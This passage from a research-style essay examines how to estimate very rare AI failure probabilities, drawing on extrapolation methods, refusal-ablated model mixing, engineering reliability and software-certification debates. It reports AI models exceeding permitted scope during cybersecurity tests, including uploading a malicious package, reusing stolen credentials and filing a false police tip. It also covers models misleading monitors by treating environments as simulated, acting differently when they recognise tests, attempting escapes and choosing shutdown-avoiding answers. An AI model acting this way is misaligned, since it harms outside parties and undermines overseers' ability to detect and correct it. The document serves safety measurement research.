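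Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the line had passed through 1 in 30,000 at the top of the test set instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast would have been 0.32%, about a fifth of the original forecast.

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. The maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, whatever the draws look like in detail, and the line describes the tail of one of them, the Gumbel distribution. But the theory doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar regularity in how success rates grow with repeated attempts. That regularity arises only if success rates are spread across the problems in a particular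 way, so such a trend can reflect the choice of prompts as much as the model.

### Forecasts for up to 100,000 prompts

Most of the tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each substance. Jones and colleagues then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the models from which Anthropic had trained them.

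They also tested whether 100,000 different system prompts, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet roles such as sales or medical assistant, would lead it to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. These answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, not just the highest. Converted from logarithms to factors, the average errors were:

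| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 11 | 12,500 |

The line was clearly more accurate than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 47, was large. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate. Anthropic's summary highlights forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, of which 86% were within a factor of ten. When 100 test prompts were used to forecast for 10,000, the baseline was slightly more accurate than the line.

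The forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a safety test, it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

The failure event was also narrow. When forecasting the worst prompt, the researchers counted only one fixed sentence about each substance, whose probability they could calculate without sampling. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in the test set would remain the worst. But 500 answers are too few to measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so this test covered much more common failures. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling as a way to estimate the probabilities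 that such forecasts need with less computation.

For individual multiple-choice questions, the forecast probability of the worst misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline.

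### A kind of prompt that the test set lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into several parts. One is noise from using only a few scores. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues found relatively few underestimates. Another is curvature, where the true tail bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous part arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set.

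In the worked example, suppose that one prompt in 50,000 belongs to such a kind and has an elicitation probability of 90%. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them. In that case the developer still forecasts 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, even though, on average, two of those prompts will have an elicitation probability of 90%.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts too. They took toxic prompts from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate for each model, the typical forecast was between 5 and 246 times too low, with no clear trend as models got larger. These forecasts used only 44 test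 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used for any of theirs.

Using more test prompts did not steadily make the forecasts more accurate. For a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low on average when made from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000, and clearly too high from 25,000. Forecasts of the toxicity of answers were also too high, probably because that score has a maximum and the extrapolated line continues past it.

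If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula won't fix the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. A gentler form of training on the toxic prompts cut it about threefold. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't protect against a kind that nobody has thought of.

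### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and varies the model. Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, uses Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which the developers of the copy had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. At every token, it mixes the two models' logits:

mixed logits = α · original + (1 − α) · altered.

At α = 0 this is the altered model, and at α = 1 the original. The logarithm of the compliance rate (the share of answers that comply with the harmful request) fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the rate was below 50%. The procedure uses this as follows:

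1. Start at α = 0.95 and lower it in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers each time, until at least half comply.
2. Raise α again in the same steps, sampling up to 100 answers each time, until none complies.
3. Fit a line to the logarithms of the non-zero compliance rates and extend it to α = 1.

For example, if 30% of answers comply at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.6, the rate falls tenfold per step of 0.1, and the estimate for the original model is 3 in a million. This estimate is sensitive to chance. If 4 of 100 answers had complied at α = 0.6 instead of 3, it would be about four times as high.

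The test used the 200 standard harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The researchers kept the requests that the original model never complied with in 100 answers, and divided them into those that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 and those that produced none. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer answers than crude Monte Carlo to tell the two groups apart equally well.

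This figure measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so it would be the same if every probability estimate were 1,000 times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested drew complete answers from the altered model, without the early switch or the mixing that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

The method's developers caution that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere, and that a tester needs a second model in which the failure is common. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, had earlier combined two models in a related way to amplify rare behaviour. In a small model fine-tuned on data that included bad medical advice, this made harmful answers to an unrelated prompt 10 to 300 times more common. Amplifying failures helps a tester find them but doesn't give their original probability.

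### How engineers weaken a structure on paper

Engineers apply the same idea by estimating the failure probability of weakened versions of a structure and extrapolating to the real one. In *Asymptotic subset simulation* (2025), Rashki, Faes and colleagues usually weaken the structure by making its inputs more variable. The real structure has a scale of λ = 1, and at λ = 0.5 every input varies twice as much. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the failure probability of the steel rod described earlier from 3 in 100,000 to 2.3%.

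The method estimates the probability at λ = 0.5 by crude Monte Carlo and then moves towards λ = 1 with a form of subset simulation. Each level is the failure region of a slightly less weakened structure, instead of a lower threshold for the performance function. After several levels, the engineer stops and fits curves such as

P(λ) ≈ q · exp(−a(λ + b)ᶜ),

where q, a, b and c are constants. The final estimate is the average of several such curves at λ = 1. Rashki and colleagues compared it with other methods on a function with several failure regions and on a vibrating oscillator. The estimates below are failures per million, with the number of runs in brackets:

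| Method | Function with 2 inputs | Oscillator with 1,501 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 15 (10 million) | 7.0 (20 million) |
| Ordinary subset simulation | 0.26 (5,500) | 8.2 (8,693) |
| Weakened structures, all levels | 15.5 (7,321) | 7.9 (5,456) |
| Extrapolation | 12.1 (2,367) | 3.9 (2,523) |
| Extrapolation from fewer levels | not reported | 1.2 (1,319) |

On the function with two inputs, ordinary subset simulation went to the wrong failure region, much as in Breitung's example, while the weakened structures led to the right one. On the oscillator, extrapolation needed fewer runs, but its estimates were too low, by a factor of almost two with 15 levels and a factor of six with eight levels.

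Rashki and colleagues point out that knowing the shape of a performance function near the average input generally doesn't help predict its shape far away. They consider weakened structures a sounder basis for extrapolation because weakening lets samples reach the failure region itself, and asymptotic theory then supports the extrapolation. This requires that the weakened structure still fails in every important way that the original does. Making the inputs more variable can even make failure less likely if the failure region is small and isolated, because more samples then land beyond it.

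No such theory supports extrapolating from a less safe language model, which may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original also gives a second type of harmful answer, with a probability of 3 in 100,000, and the alteration doesn't make this type more common. At α = 0.6 it adds almost nothing to the 3% of answers that comply in the usual way. The points still lie on a straight line, but the estimate of 3 in a million is 11 times too low.

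### Checking the trend along the way

A developer can look for such errors by checking the trend before relying on it. After fitting a line to 1,000 prompts, the developer could run 100,000 more and see whether the highest elicitation probability among them matches the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing this after release. The highest elicitation probability so far would track how close the model is to failure, and the developer could update the forecast as new prompts arrive.

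Such checks work well against gradual errors. In the oscillator test, increasing the number of levels from 8 to 15 raised the estimate from a sixth of the true value to more than half. An engineer who saw the estimate triple would know not to trust it yet.

Checks are much less likely to detect a separate failure mechanism that appears only in much larger samples. Even a check as large as OpenAI's deployment simulations would probably miss a kind of prompt that occurs once in ten million, although a billion prompts would contain about 100 of them. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test set, and they expect that reaching billions would take only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which leaves far more room for a new kind of failure.

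With mixed models, the check can take as many answers as testing the original model. In the example with two types of harmful answer, 100,000 answers at α = 0.9 would contain about six failures where the line predicts three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same number of answers from the original model would contain about three failures where the line predicts 0.3, which is much stronger evidence that the line is wrong.

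Monitoring after release covers the prompts that users send, but it gives a warning only if elicitation probabilities rise gradually before the first serious failure. If the failure has a hidden trigger, these probabilities stay at zero until someone sends the right prompt, so monitoring gives no warning.

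## What can a very small estimated probability be trusted for?

Suppose a developer reports that a model fails once in a million requests, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2 in a million. The interval covers only sampling error, which would shrink if the developer ran the same method for longer. It is reliable only if the method has found every important kind of failure, the grader judges every answer correctly, and users send the same mix of prompts as the test. If any of these conditions fails, the true probability can differ from the estimate by a factor of 1,000, and the interval will not be any wider.

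Repeated estimates may all miss the same failure region, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Ordinary random tests provide some check because they don't rely on the method to locate failures. If the developer also has 100,000 random runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the total probability of failure is 30 in a million. The developer may then have a good estimate of one in a million for the failures the method can find, but can only rule out a total above 30 in a million.

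### When the grader is wrong

False alarms and misses distort a grader's reported failure rate just as they distort a surrogate's. If the grader wrongly marks one acceptable answer in a million as a failure, a model that never fails gets a reported failure rate of one in a million. If the grader raises no false alarms but detects only 1% of failures, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests gets the same reported rate.

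People can catch false alarms by reading the flagged answers, and importance sampling makes this check essential. Suppose p is one in a million and the proposal produces 300 real failures in 1,000 answers, each with a weight of about 3 in a million. The other 700 answers have an average weight of about 1.4, so a single false alarm among them raises the estimate to about 1 in 700. This error is easy to spot because one answer accounts for nearly all of the estimate.

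Misses are harder to spot, and the grader may miss the worst cases most often. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on transcripts in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A developer who had measured the monitor's miss rate on ordinary failures would have badly overestimated its performance in this case.

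Very low published rates can depend on automated monitors. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found unauthorised data transfer in fewer than 2 in a million completions. The true rate could be higher if the monitor often misses such transfers.

### A bound for a change of inputs

Let t(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test, u(x) its probability in use, and e(x) its elicitation probability. Suppose no prompt is more than K times as likely in use as in the test, so that u(x) ≤ K · t(x) for every x. Then

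p(use) = Σ u(x) · e(x) ≤ Σ K · t(x) · e(x) = K · p(test).

The failure probability in use is therefore at most K times the failure probability in the test. If it is one in a billion in the test and K is a million, it is at most one in a thousand in use. It reaches this limit if every failing prompt becomes a million times as likely. To guarantee at most one in a million in use with the same K, a developer has to show at most one in a trillion in the test.

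A developer can sometimes calculate K for groups of prompts. Suppose chemistry questions make up 1 in 1,000 test prompts and 1 in 10 real ones. If the real chemistry questions have the same mix of wordings as the test ones, K is 100.

Users who search for failures don't meet this condition, because they try different wordings until one works, then send that one every time. For someone who always sends prompt x, K is 1/t(x). If the prompt has 50 tokens, each with a probability of about 1 in 10 under the test distribution, K is about 10⁵⁰ and the bound rules out nothing. In Angell and colleagues' tests, an ordinary rewording raised one request's elicitation probability by a factor of about two million.

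Including attacks in the test limits K, the largest factor by which any prompt is more likely in deployment than in the test. If 1 in 1,000 test prompts comes from a program that generates attacks, K is at most 1,000 for a user who draws prompts from the same program. An overall failure probability of one in a billion then guarantees that the failure probability for that user is at most one in a million. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that the program can't generate. ARC's proposal to make the input distribution "wide enough" to cover any possible deployment input amounts to keeping K finite, but a finite K can still be far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

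### The argument from aircraft software

Safety engineers had a similar debate about aircraft software, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

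Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a clean record. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester started with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it survives another t hours is

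t₀/(t₀ + t).

The tester can therefore give the system only a 50% chance of lasting as long again without failing. If a chatbot has handled a million requests without failing, it has a 50% chance of doing the same for the next million, but only a 0.1% chance for the next billion.

Greater confidence requires other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's past record, but under similar assumptions, a developer whose n past projects all succeeded has an expected probability of only (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next, or about 92% after ten successes. Mathematical proofs help, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real system.

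Testing looks more practical for some AI systems. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten hours takes about 1.3 years. Developers can also run many copies of a language model at once. Showing that the failure probability is at most one in a billion per request takes three billion runs without a failure, which may be affordable for short answers. If each run is a ten-hour agent task, however, a million copies running at once would need about three and a half years.

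Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. With longer tests, more of the doubt concerns the test environment and the grader. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

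The past record may be even less useful for learned systems than for ordinary software. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which the model could complete its task only by going beyond the permitted scope. Four models from the Claude 4.6 to 4.8 generations took a severely harmful action in 21% to 39% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82%, so an estimate based on its predecessors would have been far too low.

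### How much can prior evidence add?

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an expert's confidence is worth. Suppose the expert believes with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and says nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the expert is right and always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next request is then

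y · (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

Suppose a rare-event method estimates the probability of catastrophic behaviour at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the method, grader or input distribution is badly wrong. If we assume the worst case, that catastrophic behaviour is certain when the estimate is wrong, the overall probability is about 1 in 100. The 1% doubt contributes 10,000 times as much to that figure as the estimate itself. Reducing the estimate to one in a billion changes the overall probability almost not at all unless the chance of a serious error also falls.

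Clean runs quickly reduce the effect of the doubt, because they rule out a system that nearly always fails. With the same 99% confidence, about 3,700 clean runs bring the worst case down to 2 in a million. With 90% confidence, it takes about 39,000. Without prior evidence, it would take 1.5 million clean runs to get a 95% upper bound of 2 in a million.

The saving depends on the original confidence being justified, and no number of failure-free runs can bring the worst-case estimate below y. To get a lower estimate, the expert must assign some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a simple, partly verified program, but the assumption is hard to defend for a large language model. They also assume that the grader makes no errors and that the tests are representative.

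Regulators faced such doubts about the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software that was to shut the reactor down was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so engineers reviewed the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it.

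AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they can't simply multiply the layers' failure probabilities. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail once in a million times only if their failures are independent. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that accompanied the model's harmful actions also misled the monitor.

### Long tasks and unplanned failures

An agent that takes many actions has many chances to fail. If each action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, a task with 1,000 actions would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of at least one failure.

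Actions in a long task aren't independent, though. The runs in Anthropic's September report lasted between 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. A test of isolated steps can therefore miss a failure that develops over a whole task.

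Anthropic found these failures only when it scanned transcripts of past runs. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve hidden data from another computer. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's planned tests had never combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

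The frequency of such incidents depends heavily on which runs count:

| Runs | Recorded cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs with possible internet access, July report | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 2 in 100,000 |
| Transcripts of many kinds, September report | 4 incidents in about 481 million transcripts | 8 in a billion |
| AISI's cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |

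The first row comes from Anthropic's original review, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and defines failure more broadly, as any action beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations. In that test, AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. None of the three shares is an estimate of how often Claude does such things for ordinary users.

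A test can also miss a failure that its definition of failure leaves out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited software flaws, worked around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A grader that checked only for the forbidden actions could have passed the run. Anthropic considered the cases in its October report much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

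### When a model thinks it is being tested

The change-of-inputs bound shows how misleading the estimate can be if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the OpenAI measurements described earlier, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Conversations it did not label as evaluations therefore make up 94.6% of real use but at most 1.1% of such a test, so K is at least 94.6/1.1, or 86.

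Suppose this model failed once in a million times when it recognised a test and once in 1,000 times otherwise. If 1.1% of test samples passed for real use, the test would give a failure probability of 1.2 in 100,000, while the probability in use would be 95 in 100,000, about 79 times higher. For OpenAI's replayed conversations, K is only about 1.1, because at most about 14% of them looked like tests to the model. Both calculations assume that the conversations in each group are otherwise alike, and that the model's labelling of conversations as test or real matches whatever affects its behaviour.

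Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it considered the computers real but the people bots or actors. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs.

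Those rates may be higher than in real use, because the exercise was a simulation, as the models believed, and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. But a developer can't dismiss the results just because the model thought nothing was real. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the signs of reality clearer, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, and later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

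### Ranking, tracking a fix and certifying

Ranking models is the least demanding use of an estimate, because an error that multiplies every model's estimate by 100 leaves their order unchanged. The models must be tested with the same prompts and grader, and the gap between them must be larger than the sampling error. With 150 runs per model, the standard error of a rate near 30% is about 4 percentage points. The exercise shows that Mythos 5 (82%) was worse than Mythos 5.1 (33%), but not whether Mythos 5.1 was worse than Opus 5.

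A ranking also applies only to the failure event tested. In a separate test, Opus 5 tried to escape a restricted computing environment in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% and Mythos 5 in 59%, although Sonnet 4.6 had done far better than Mythos 5 in the cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic warns against using these tests for a precise ranking because the results depend on how the automated auditor works.

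To track a fix, a developer has to detect a change in one model and check that the fix hasn't caused another failure. Two independent estimates, each with a relative standard error of 46% like the subset simulation estimate described earlier, can differ by a factor of about 3.4 by chance. A fall in the estimate from 10 to 5 in a million would therefore be weak evidence of improvement.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make software. Sampling from a proposal distribution designed around the old failure will show whether that failure has become rarer, but it may never reveal a new failure introduced by the repair. The developer also needs to search for failures again and run ordinary tests on a wide range of prompts.

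Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 shows how variation between training runs can hide a real change. The company trained one version with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

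Certifying that a model is safe requires an upper limit on the total failure probability in use. Suppose the estimate is one in a million, the grader detects half of all failures, and K is 100. The limit is then 2 × 100 in a million, or 1 in 5,000, even with no sampling error. If there is also a 1% chance that the method has missed something much larger, the limit rises to just over 1 in 100. The developer can lower the limit with failure-free runs on representative inputs, better checks on the grader and a more realistic test.

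Established safety rules handle this difficulty differently. British nuclear guidance from 1991 let engineers assume a failure probability no better than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Aviation guidance of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods didn't give trustworthy results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are still "so often wrong".

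Recent AI risk reports rely on broader evidence. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report that its models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The sabotage case in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) combines prior expectations, based on earlier models and training incentives, with an alignment assessment. Rare-event estimates could become part of such a case, but AISI still lists low-probability estimation as an open research problem. A regulator who asks for such an estimate now should also ask how confident the developer is in it and why, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommended for software.
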